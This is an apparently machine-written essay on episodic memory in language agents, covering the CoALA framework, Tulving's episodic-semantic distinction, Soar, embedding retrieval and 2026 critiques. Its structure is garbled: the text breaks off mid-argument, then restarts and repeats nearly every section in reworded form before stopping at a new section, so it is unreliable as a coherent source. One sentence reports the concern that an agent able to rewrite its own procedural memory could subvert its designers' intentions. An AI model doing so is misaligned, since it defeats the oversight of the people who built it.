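# Episodic Memory in Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents

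## What episodic memory means in a language agent

A language agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions in an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a game, and receives observations back. Its episodic memory is its long-term store of the situations it has met, what it did in them and what happened next. The term comes from the psychology of human memory. Researchers who built symbolic AI programs adopted it in the 2000s, and it has been common among people who build language agents since about 2023. They do not all define it the same way, and a designer's definition shapes what the agent records.

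Agents need such a store because a language model keeps nothing between calls. A program sends the model a prompt and the model returns a continuation, but its weights (the numbers set by training) don't change. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the program resends the whole conversation with each new message. That works until the session ends or the text outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week with no memory. Every Monday it has to relearn the directories, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

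Anything that should outlast a call therefore has to sit outside the model, in a file or a database, and the agent's code has to copy the useful part of it back into a later prompt. Du writes this as a pair of equations. In words, they are:

action = policy(input, read(memory, input), goals)

new memory = update(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The policy is usually the language model together with its prompt. The read function selects what to retrieve from memory, and the update function can add, summarise, merge or delete entries. Because each action depends on what the memory holds, and the next state of the memory depends on the action, a single bad entry can distort many later decisions.

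### How an agent finds a stored record

Most agents look things up by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. That model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. For example, "The build failed because a library is missing" and "compilation error: dependency not found" share no words, but their embeddings are close together.

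Cosine similarity is the usual measure of that closeness. It treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. The value depends only on the arrows' directions, because their lengths cancel out, and it is 1 when they point the same way. For embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

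In top-k retrieval, the agent embeds a description of its current situation, compares it with each stored record's key (the part of the record used for comparison), and copies the k best matches into the prompt. The designer chooses k, often a single-digit number. With millions of records, the software uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons and occasionally misses a good match. Du notes that the agent can use such a store to find the record most similar to the present, but not to learn what caused what.

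### The CoALA framework

By 2023 nearly every paper on agents had its own words for these parts. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023; published 2024), known as CoALA, proposed a common vocabulary taken from cognitive architectures, a family of AI programs that goes back several decades. A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery of an agent (its memories, its way of perceiving, its procedure for deciding), to which a designer adds knowledge for particular tasks. The older ones used production rules of the form "if this holds, do that". A textbook example is a thermostat rule that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

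Language models are analogous to production rules, which rewrite one string into another. A language model extends a string X to X followed by Y, but it assigns a probability to every possible Y instead of following one rule that a person wrote. Production rules needed a control structure around them to make an agent, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that the same kind of structure can make an agent out of a language model.

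Their framework has four memories. Working memory holds the information for the current decision: what the agent has just perceived, its goals, its intermediate reasoning, and whatever it has fetched from elsewhere. It is a data structure in the agent's program, so it can hold more than any one prompt. For each call to the model, the program builds a prompt from part of working memory, then parses the reply and stores the result back there.

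The other three memories are long-term. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. It can start as a copy of Wikipedia or a game manual, and the agent can add facts it has worked out. Procedural memory is know-how, stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. The designer has to supply it at the start, whereas the other long-term stores can begin empty. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing facts or episodes, since a bad change can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

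In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, episodic memory "stores experience from earlier decision cycles". This experience can be a set of training input-output pairs, which a program can search for the cases most like a new question, or a flow of past events, like the running log of a simulated character. It can also be a collection of game trajectories, each the ordered sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. XTX, a game-playing agent cited in the paper, stores its high-scoring trajectories and periodically fine-tunes a small language model on them, so that the model learns how to play from past games.

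A decision cycle is one pass of the agent's loop and can include four kinds of action. The table lists what each one reads and changes.

| Action | Reads from | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | long-term memory | working memory | fetching a past attempt at a similar task |
| Reasoning | working memory | working memory | having the model summarise the latest observation |
| Learning | working memory | long-term memory | storing the trajectory of a finished task |
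| Grounding | working memory | the outside world | calling a web service, moving a robot, answering a customer |

The cycle begins with planning, in which the agent retrieves and reasons, perhaps several times, to propose one or more actions, evaluate them and select one. It then executes the selected action, which is always either grounding or learning, observes the result and starts again. Under this scheme, the agent chooses whether to use its turn to save an experience or to act in the world. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that in most agents, however, the designer fixes when memories are written, for example at the end of every task, and the model chooses only the external actions.

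*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* distinguishes an agent's memory from its environment by whether the agent controls it. The live Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it without warning, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as its memory.

### From Tulving to Soar

Endel Tulving introduced the word "episodic" to psychology in a 1972 chapter. In a 1987 note, he recalled helping to organise a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where three papers on language understanding used a new term, "semantic memory". It seemed to him that the speakers were not discussing the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, and that this older kind now needed a name. "Event memory" was already in use for something else, so he took the positive form of "nonepisodic memory", an expression he had found in a book by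 S. Munsat. He added that the distinction was not original, since philosophers and students of memory disorders had long said similar things.

According to Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, Tulving's 1972 chapter described episodic memory as storing information about dated events and their relations in time and space, or, more simply, memories of "personally experienced unique events". Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, with no record of how it was acquired. For example, a person can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing when they learned it. Tulving also held that semantic memory is less prone to forgetting, and that the two overlap and constantly interact. In later work he emphasised the subjective experience of remembering, the awareness of having lived through the event.

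Engineers made little use of subjective experience, but they kept much of Tulving's account. The main work in this tradition was done in Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s and gained an episodic memory much later. Nuxoll and Laird (2012), in *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory*, took three requirements from Tulving's 1983 book. Storage has to be automatic, because deciding what to remember would disturb the task and an agent can seldom tell in advance which experiences will matter. A memory has to carry some indication of time, at least relative to other memories. It also has to be "autonoetic", a word Tulving used for awareness of oneself in past time. In Soar it means that the agent can tell a retrieved memory from what it is currently sensing, which a programmer can check.

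Their reasons for wanting such a memory apply almost unchanged to language agents. An agent that recalls what an action led to last time can predict what the action will do now, avoid past failures, and use its memory of places outside its view as a kind of extra sense. An earlier paper, *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory* (Nuxoll and Laird, 2007), had connected the idea to case-based reasoning, an older technique in which a program solves a new problem by adapting its stored solution to an old one. In a typical case-based system, a person designs the fields of each case for one task, whereas Soar's episodic memory was meant to serve the same purpose for any task.

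Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes semantic memory as what an agent "knows" and episodic memory as what it "remembers". In one of his examples, someone asks when you last saw your mother's sister. You use semantic memory to identify her and episodic memory to recall the most recent time you saw her. Soar automatically records a snapshot of the agent's current situation in episodic memory after every decision, but an agent adds facts to semantic memory only by a deliberate step.

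CoALA's definition is looser than this. The contents still come from the agent's past, but they need not be stored automatically or time-stamped, and a retrieved episode need not look different from a present observation. The lack of this last requirement is easy to overlook when everything reaches the model as text in one prompt.

### What an agent may read and write

Sumers and colleagues show how a designer would use the framework with the example of a retail assistant that helps customers find products. Its semantic memory is the set of items for sale, and its episodic memory holds each customer's earlier purchases and interactions. Its procedural memory holds the functions that query these two memories, and its working memory tracks the current conversation.

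The assistant can read and write episodic memory, since it has to store new interactions with customers. It can read but not write semantic and procedural memory, because it should not alter the inventory or its own code. Suppose a customer returned two pairs of shoes last winter because they were too narrow. When the same customer asks for boots, the assistant can retrieve that episode, use it to guess what the customer wants, and check whether search results fit before showing them. At the end of the conversation, it stores a summary of what happened as a new episode.

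This exercise is useful to a designer because it forces a separate decision about write access for each store, and a write to the wrong store is an error that persists. But the example also stretches the definition of episodic memory. The sketch puts purchase history there, even though a purchase the customer made before the shop installed the assistant is not experience from any of the assistant's decision cycles. The training pairs in the list of examples are not the agent's experience either, because they come from a dataset.

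### A broad definition and a strict one

The definition is also broad in a way that affects how to design a record. Generative Agents (Park et al., 2023) simulated a small town of 25 characters. Each character had a memory stream, a list of its observations that the program extended one entry at a time. In a typical entry given by Du, Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm. The system scored entries by recency, importance and relevance to decide which to retrieve. Sumers and colleagues classify this list as episodic memory without reservation. They classify the conclusions that a character drew from the entries, such as "I like to ski now", as semantic memory.

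Under CoALA's definition, a plain list of observations and a structured record of an action and its result are both episodic memories, because both consist of experience from earlier decision cycles. Suppose a coding agent's build fails, the agent switches a library to an older version, and the build then passes. A flat store, meaning a list of separate entries with no stored links between them, would hold three time-stamped entries. A structured record would hold one entry that links the failure to the change and the change to the passing build.

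Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls episodic memory the missing piece for long-running agents, ask for more. They list five properties. The memory is long-term: it lasts however long the agent runs, without its performance degrading. It is explicit, so that the agent can answer questions about the contents and reason over them. It is single-shot, meaning that one exposure is enough to form it. It is instance-specific, in that it preserves the details of one particular sequence of events, which can include the reasoning behind a past decision. And it is contextual: it binds the event to when, where and why it happened. Their comparison with other kinds of memory in humans and animals looks like this:

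| Memory | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only episodic memory has all five. Working memory comes closest, and it fails only because it does not last.

The table simplifies the distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg cite experiments in which people learned new concepts from a single trial, so "single-shot" does not neatly separate the two even in humans. It hardly separates them at all in a language agent, which can store a price from a web page in one step, just as it stores an event, because both are writes of text to a database. In an agent, the distinction rests mainly on the last two columns, because an episode includes the occasion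 on which the agent learned it and a fact does not.

Pink and colleagues also rate existing methods against the five properties, and in 2025 none had all five. Methods that keep everything in the context window lack only the long-term property, which some researchers expect longer windows to supply. Retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches chunks of stored text into the prompt, is rated long-term and explicit, but unclear on single-shot learning and instance-specificity. It fails on context because the usual implementation stores little about where a chunk came from or how it relates to other chunks. Variants that store a graph of linked items are rated unclear on context instead of failing.

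In the build example above, the three separate lines and the single linked entry both last, allow the agent to reason over them, and describe one particular morning, but they differ in context. The agent can tell from the separate lines when each thing happened, though it has to infer why the build passed, and retrieval may well return one line without the other two. The linked entry states the connection. The stricter account therefore gives a reason to prefer structured records, while the looser definition does not.

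### Criticisms of the taxonomy

In 2026, critics of CoALA's memory types were more concerned with what follows from calling a memory episodic than with which memories count as episodic.

Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, objects that CoALA groups episodic and semantic memory together as long-term memory without giving them separate rules for updating, decay or who may share them. He gives the example of two entries about LoRA, a low-compute method for adapting a trained model. One records that LoRA reaches 95% of the quality of full fine-tuning, and the other records that the user corrected the agent about LoRA yesterday. He argues that the factual claim should stay until better evidence replaces it, when the store should keep both versions and mark the old one as superseded. The memory of being corrected should fade unless it recurs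 often enough to become a lasting lesson.

One system Roynard criticizes is NornicDB, a database for AI agents in which stored items lose weight over time. The half-life is 7 days for episodic memories and 69 days for semantic ones. With exponential decay, a fact stored a year ago would keep less than 3% of its original weight, even if it was still true. Roynard also cites BEAM, a benchmark of agent memory, where every system scored below 0.05 on resolving contradictions at ten million tokens (word fragments) of history.

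The examples make a good case that facts and events age differently, and Tulving made a similar point in 1972. The benchmark result is weaker evidence for Roynard's proposal to split the agent's state into four layers, each with its own rules of persistence, because it shows only that current systems handle contradictions badly. His implementations show that such layers can be built, but not that they would handle contradictions well. He also grants that merging the layers for facts and for lessons learned from experience would be a workable simplification if each entry had a field for how stable it is. It is far from obvious that experiences should fade by default, since an agent that forgets last month's failed deployment because it happened only once is likely to repeat the failure.

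The other criticism is that language agents often don't enforce the separation between kinds of memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, compare them with Soar, whose design kept its memories separate. In a language agent, a skill, a fact and an episode are often all text entries in one store, "distinguished only by a tag". Nothing at run time stops a lesson about how to do something from silently overwriting a fact, and a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it. They say that CoALA has the same gap, since it presents its modules as isolated but provides nothing to isolate them. They also find that the typical episodic log saves the surface text of an event without its source, its time or any indication of how far to trust it.

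In Laird's description of Soar, semantic and episodic memory both held the same kind of symbolic graph that working memory uses, but the architecture handled them differently. It wrote episodes automatically and facts on request. The agent retrieved a fact by describing a single concept and an episode by describing part of a whole situation, and from that episode it could step forward or backward to neighbouring ones. If that is right, the trouble with current agents is that they run every kind of text through the same write process and the same top-k search, not that they store everything as text.

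### What a defender of CoALA can answer

A defender of CoALA can argue that it is a descriptive framework, which leaves rules for updating and decay to the designer. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls it a default reference taxonomy that classifies memory by what it stores, and contrasts it with a scheme that classifies memory by the operations a system supports. Rules for updating and decay belong to the operations. Sumers and colleagues compare their vocabulary to that of the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe sequential decision problems by states, actions, transitions and rewards. Nobody faults that formalism for not specifying which reward to use. They also noted in 2023 that modifying and deleting memories were understudied in language agents, so they had already reported the gap Roynard points to. The retail assistant does give its memories different rules,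 since it can write to one and only read the others, but its designer chose those rules.

The history of the terms also supports the defence. According to Renoult and Rugg, Tulving offered the 1972 distinction as a "pre-theoretical position", without claiming that the two memories were separate systems in any deep sense. Tulving later recalled that many psychologists adopted the words as "purely descriptive terms" for two sorts of memory study and declined to argue about whether the distinction went any deeper. He renewed the stronger claim only in 1983, after psychologists had made use of the looser version for about a decade. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, similarly recommends that agent builders treat the cognitive terms as a design vocabulary that motivates questions but prescribes no architecture. It adds that many memory failures come from collapsing different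 types into one vector store or one summary. The vocabulary is useful here because a designer who has no words for the types is unlikely to notice having merged them.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping episodes and abstractions apart. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports on agents that worked through a stream of abstract puzzles and could choose to retain an episode, delete it, or consolidate it into a general lesson. The agents mostly retained the raw episodes, and they did better than agents that had to consolidate. The paper recommends architectures in which episodes and abstractions have distinct roles, but concedes that raw histories cannot grow forever. The distinction affects performance, as CoALA's defenders would hope, and it does so because the two need different treatment, as the critics say.

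Classification is where I think the defence runs into real difficulty.

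## What episodic memory means in a language agent

A language agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions in an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a game, and receives observations back. Its episodic memory is the long-term store of its own past experience: the situations it met, what it did in them and what happened next. The term comes from the psychology of human memory. Researchers building symbolic AI programs adopted it in the 2000s, and since about 2023 it has been common among people who build agents on language models. These builders do not all define it the same way, and a designer's definition shapes what the agent records.

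Agents need such a store because a language model keeps nothing between calls. A program sends the model a prompt and the model returns a continuation, but its weights (the numbers set in training) don't change. When a chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation, the program around the model is resending the whole conversation with each new message. That works until the session ends or the text outgrows the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week with no memory. Every Monday it has to relearn the directory structure, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

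Anything that should outlast a call therefore has to sit outside the model, in a file or a database, and the agent's code has to copy the useful part of it back into a later prompt. Du writes this as a pair of equations. In words, they are:

action = policy(input, read(memory, input), goals)

new memory = update(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The policy is usually the language model together with its prompt. The read function selects what to retrieve from memory, and the update function can add, summarise, merge or delete entries. Each action depends on what the memory holds and affects its next state, so a single bad entry can distort many later decisions.

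### How an agent finds a stored record

Most agents look things up by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. The model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For example, "The build failed because a library is missing" and "compilation error: dependency not found" share no words, but their embeddings are close together.

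Cosine similarity is the usual measure of that closeness. It treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |a| is the length of the arrow. Length cancels out, so the result depends only on the arrows' directions, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. For embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

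In top-k retrieval, the agent embeds a description of its current situation, compares the embedding with the key of every stored record (the part used for comparison), and copies the k best matches into the prompt. The designer chooses k, often a single-digit number. With millions of records, the software uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons and sometimes misses a good match. Du notes that the agent can use such a store to find the record most similar to the present but not to determine what caused what, a limit that matters for the design of records.

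### The CoALA framework

By 2023 nearly every paper on agents had its own words for these parts. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023; published 2024), known as CoALA, proposed a common set of terms drawn from cognitive architectures, a family of AI programs that goes back several decades. A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery of an agent (its memories, its way of perceiving, its procedure for deciding), into which a designer loads knowledge for particular tasks. The older ones ran on production rules of the form "if this holds, do that". A classic example is a thermostat rule that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

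Language models are analogous to production rules. A production rule rewrites one string into another, and a language model extends a string X to X followed by Y, but it assigns a probability to every possible Y instead of following one rule that a person wrote. Production rules needed a control structure around them to make an agent, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that the same kind of structure can make an agent out of a language model.

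*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes a framework with four memories. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, including its latest perceptions, its goals, intermediate reasoning, and information fetched from elsewhere. It is a data structure in the agent's program and persists from one model call to the next. For each call, the program builds a prompt from part of working memory, then parses the model's reply and stores the result there.

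The other three memories are long-term. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. It can include a copy of Wikipedia or a game manual, and the agent can add facts it has worked out. Procedural memory is know-how, stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. The designer has to supply it at the start, whereas the other long-term stores can begin empty. Sumers and colleagues consider changing procedural memory much riskier than writing facts or episodes, since a bad change can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

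*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* says that episodic memory "stores experience from earlier decision cycles". This experience can include training input-output pairs, which a program can search for the cases most like a new question; a flow of past events, like the running log of a simulated character; or a collection of game trajectories, each the ordered sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The paper cites XTX, a game-playing agent that stores its high-scoring trajectories and periodically fine-tunes a small language model on them, turning its episodes into know-how.

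A decision cycle is one pass of the agent's loop, and four kinds of action can occur in it. The table lists what each reads and changes.

| Action | Reads from | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | long-term memory | working memory | fetching a past attempt at a similar task |
| Reasoning | working memory | working memory | having the model summarise the latest observation |
| Learning | working memory | long-term memory | storing the trajectory of a finished task |
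| Grounding | working memory | the outside world | calling a web service, moving a robot, answering a customer |

The cycle begins with planning, in which the agent retrieves and reasons, perhaps several times, to propose one or more actions, evaluate them and select one. It then executes the selected action, which is always either grounding or learning, observes the result and starts again. In this scheme, saving an experience is an action the agent can select instead of acting in the world. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that in most agents the designer fixes a schedule for writing, for example at the end of every task, and the model chooses only the external actions.

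"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" also uses control to separate an agent's memory from its environment. The live Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it without warning. An offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as its memory.

### From Tulving to Soar

Endel Tulving introduced the word "episodic" to psychology in a 1972 chapter, and he recalled its origin in a short 1987 note. In 1971 he had helped organise a conference in Pittsburgh, where three papers on language understanding used a new term, "semantic memory". He thought this differed from the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, and that the older kind now needed a name. "Event memory" was already in use for something else, so he adopted "episodic memory" after finding the expression "nonepisodic memory" in a small book by S. Munsat. He added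 that the distinction between the two kinds of memory was not at all original, since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had long said similar things.

In *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, Renoult and Rugg summarise Tulving's 1972 chapter. Episodic memory stores information about dated events and their relations in time and space, or, more simply, memories of "personally experienced unique events". Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. It does not include how that knowledge was acquired, so a person can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing when they learned it. Tulving also held that semantic memory is less prone to forgetting, and that the two kinds of memory overlap and interact. His later work instead emphasised the subjective experience of remembering, the awareness of having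 lived through the event.

Engineers had little use for subjective experience, but they kept more of Tulving's account of episodic memory than one might expect. They did so mainly through Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s and gained an episodic memory much later. Nuxoll and Laird (2012), in *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory*, took three requirements from Tulving's 1983 book. Storage has to be automatic, because deciding what to remember would disturb the task and because an agent can seldom tell in advance which experiences will matter. A memory has to carry some indication of time, at least relative to other memories. It also has to be "autonoetic", which for Tulving meant awareness of oneself in past time. In Soar it means that the agent can tell a retrieved memory from what it is currently sensing, which a programmer can check.

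Nuxoll and Laird's reasons for giving an agent episodic memory apply almost unchanged to language agents. An agent that recalls what an action led to last time can predict what it will do now. It can also avoid repeating past failures and remember places it can't currently see, which gives it a kind of extra sense. In the earlier *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll and Laird (2007) connected the idea to case-based reasoning, an older technique in which a program solves a new problem by adapting its stored solution to an old one. A person typically designs the fields of each case for one task, but Nuxoll and Laird wanted Soar's episodic memory to serve the same purpose for any task.

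In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) distinguishes semantic memory, which holds what an agent "knows", from episodic memory, which holds what it "remembers". In one of his examples, someone asks when you last saw your mother's sister. You use semantic memory to identify her and episodic memory to recall the most recent time you saw her. Soar automatically records a snapshot of the agent's current situation in episodic memory after every decision, but facts enter semantic memory only through a deliberate step.

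CoALA's definition is looser than this. It keeps the idea that the contents come from the agent's past, but it does not require automatic storage, a time stamp, or any difference in appearance between a retrieved episode and a present observation. The last omission is easy to overlook when everything reaches the model as text in one prompt.

### What an agent may read and write

To show how a designer would use the framework, Sumers and colleagues describe a retail assistant that helps customers find products. Its semantic memory holds the items for sale, and its episodic memory holds each customer's earlier purchases and interactions. Its procedural memory holds the functions that query these two memories, and its working memory tracks the current conversation.

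The assistant may read and write episodic memory because it has to store new customer interactions. It may only read semantic and procedural memory, because it should not alter the inventory or its own code. Suppose a customer returned two pairs of shoes last winter because they were too narrow. When the customer later asks for boots, the assistant can fetch that episode, use it to guess what the customer wants, and check whether search results are suitable before showing them. At the end of the conversation, it summarises what happened and stores the summary as a new episode.

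This exercise is useful to a designer because it requires a separate decision about write access for each store, and a write to the wrong store is an error that tends to persist. But the example also stretches the definition. The sketch puts purchase history in episodic memory, yet a purchase made before the shop installed the assistant is not experience from any of the assistant's decision cycles. The training pairs in the list of examples stretch the definition too, because they come from a dataset and not from anything the agent did.

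### A broad definition and a strict one

The definition is also broad in another way, which affects how to design a record. Generative Agents (Park et al., 2023) simulated a small town of 25 characters. Each character had a memory stream, a list to which the program added each of the character's observations as a separate entry. Du gives a typical entry: Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm. The system retrieved entries by scoring them for recency, importance and relevance. Sumers and colleagues classify this list as episodic memory, and the conclusions a character drew from it, such as "I like to ski now", as semantic memory.

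By CoALA's definition, a plain list of observations and a structured record of an action and its result are both episodic memories, because both contain experience from earlier decision cycles. Suppose a coding agent sees a build fail, switches a library to an older version and sees the build pass. A flat store, which keeps entries separate with no links between them, would hold three time-stamped lines. A structured record would hold one entry that links the failure to the change and the change to the passing build.

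Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls episodic memory the missing piece for long-running agents, ask for more. They list five properties. The memory is long-term: it lasts however long the agent runs, and the agent's performance does not degrade. It is explicit, so that the agent can answer questions about the contents and reason over them. It is single-shot, meaning that one exposure is enough to form it. It is instance-specific, in that it preserves the details of one particular sequence of events, which can include the reasoning behind a past decision. And it is contextual: it binds the event to when, where and why it happened. Their comparison with other kinds of memory in humans and animals looks like this:

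| Memory | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only episodic memory has all five. Working memory comes closest, and it fails only because it does not last.

The table simplifies the distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg cite experiments in which people learned new concepts from a single trial, so "single-shot" does not separate the two neatly even in humans. It hardly separates them at all in a language agent, because storing either one means writing text to a database. An agent that reads a price on a web page can store it as a fact in one step, just as it stores an event. In an agent, the difference lies mainly in the last two columns,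 because an episode keeps the occasion on which the agent learned something and a fact does not.

Pink and colleagues also rate existing methods against the five properties, and as of 2025 none had all five. Methods that keep everything in the context window have every property except long-term storage, which some researchers expect longer windows to provide. Retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique that fetches chunks of stored text into the prompt, is long-term and explicit. They rate it as unclear on single-shot learning and instance-specificity. It fails on context because the usual implementation stores little about where a chunk came from or how it relates to other chunks. They rate variants that store a graph of linked items as unclear on context.

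In the example of the coding agent's failed build, the three separate lines and the single linked entry are both lasting records of one particular morning that the agent can reason over. They differ in context, because only the linked entry states why the build passed. From the separate lines, the agent can recover when each thing happened but has to infer the connection, and retrieval may well return one line without the other two. The stricter account therefore gives a reason to prefer structured records that the looser definition does not.

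### Criticisms of the taxonomy

In 2026, critics of CoALA's memory types were less concerned with which memories count as episodic than with what follows from calling them episodic.

Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, objects that CoALA groups episodic and semantic memory together as long-term memory without giving them different rules for updating, decay or ownership. His example is a pair of entries about LoRA, a method for adapting a trained model with little compute. One is the claim that LoRA reaches 95% of the quality of full fine-tuning, and the other is a record that the user corrected the agent about LoRA yesterday. In his view, the factual claim should stay until better evidence replaces it, and the store should then keep both versions and mark the old one as superseded. The memory of the correction should fade unless the correction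 recurs often enough to become a lasting lesson.

Roynard names NornicDB, a database for AI agents, as a system that gets this wrong. Its stored items lose weight over time, with a half-life of 7 days for episodic memories and 69 days for semantic ones. With exponential decay, a fact stored a year ago would keep less than 3% of its original weight, even if it were still true. Roynard also points to BEAM, a benchmark of agent memory, where every system scored below 0.05 on resolving contradictions at ten million tokens (word fragments) of history.

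The examples make a good case that facts and events age differently, and Tulving said something close to this in 1972. The benchmark result is weaker evidence for Roynard's remedy, which is to split the agent's state into four layers, each with its own rules of persistence. The result shows that current systems handle contradictions badly, but not that separate layers would handle them well, and his own implementations show only that such layers can be built. He also grants that two of the layers could workably be merged if each entry had an extra field for how stable it is. It is also far from obvious that experiences should fade by default, since an agent that forgets last month's failed deployment because it happened only once is likely to repeat the mistake.

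The other criticism is that nothing enforces the separation between kinds of memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) compare language agents with Soar in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. Soar's design kept its memories separate, but in a language agent a skill, a fact and an episode are often all text entries in one store, "distinguished only by a tag". Nothing at run time stops a lesson about how to do something from silently overwriting a fact, and the content of a deleted record can remain in a summary. They say that CoALA has the same problem because it presents its modules as isolated but provides no mechanism to isolate them. They find similar carelessness in episodic stores, which typically log the surface text of an event without its source, its time or any indication of how far to trust it.

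Laird's description of Soar supports this, with a qualification. Soar's semantic and episodic memories both held the same kind of symbolic graph that working memory uses, but the architecture handled them differently. It wrote episodes automatically and facts on request. The agent retrieved a fact by describing a single concept and an episode by describing part of a whole situation. After finding an episode, it could step forward or backward to the neighbouring ones. If that is right, the problem with current agents is that they put every kind of text through the same write process and the same top-k search, not that they store everything as text.

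### What a defender of CoALA can answer

A defender can argue that CoALA is a descriptive framework, which leaves rules for updating and decay to the designer. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls it a default reference taxonomy that classifies memory by what it stores, and contrasts it with a scheme that classifies memory by the operations a system supports, which include updating and decay. Sumers and colleagues compare their vocabulary to that of the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe sequential decision problems by states, actions, transitions and rewards, and nobody faults that formalism for not specifying which reward to use. They also noted in 2023 that few people had studied how language agents should modify and delete memories, so the gap Roynard points to is close to one they reported. The retail assistant's memories do have different rules, since it can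 write to one and only read others, but the designer chose those rules.

The history of the terms also supports using them loosely. According to Renoult and Rugg, Tulving offered the 1972 distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a "pre-theoretical position", without claiming that the two were separate systems in any deep sense. Tulving later recalled that many psychologists adopted the words as "purely descriptive terms" for two kinds of memory study and declined to argue about whether the distinction went deeper. He pressed the stronger claim in 1983, after psychologists had been using the looser version for about a decade. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, likewise advises agent builders to treat the cognitive terms as a design vocabulary that motivates questions but does not prescribe an architecture. It adds that many memory failures come from collapsing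 different types into one vector store or one summary. The vocabulary helps here because a designer who has no words for the types is unlikely to notice having merged them.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping episodes and abstractions separate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports on agents that worked through a stream of abstract puzzles and could choose to retain an episode, delete it, or consolidate it by rewriting it into a general lesson. These agents retained raw episodes by default and did better than agents that had to consolidate. The paper recommends an architecture that gives episodes and abstractions distinct roles, though it acknowledges that raw histories cannot grow forever. This result helps both sides. The distinction affects performance, as CoALA's defenders would hope, and it does so because episodes and abstractions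 need different treatment, as the critics say.

The shared vocabulary is harder to defend as a way of classifying memories, because different readers sometimes classify the same memory differently. Reflexion, an agent from 2023, writes a short critique of its own failed attempt and puts it in the prompt for the next one. Sumers and colleagues call the stored critique semantic knowledge, and give the example "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". Du and *Procedural Graphs* (2026), a paper on procedural memory, both list Reflexion as episodic. Either label is defensible, since the sentence looks like a fact but came from one attempt and is true of one kitchen. Whichever label a designer uses, the agent still needs a link from the lesson to the attempt behind it, so that it can check the lesson against that attempt if it is in a different kitchen or the critique was wrong.

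## How flat stores rank observations by recency, importance and relevance

The best-known flat store is the memory stream, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) designed in *Generative Agents* for the characters of a simulated town, Smallville. The characters cook breakfast, go to work and gossip about a local election, and the researchers wanted observers to find this behaviour believable. A language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, generated everything the characters said and did.

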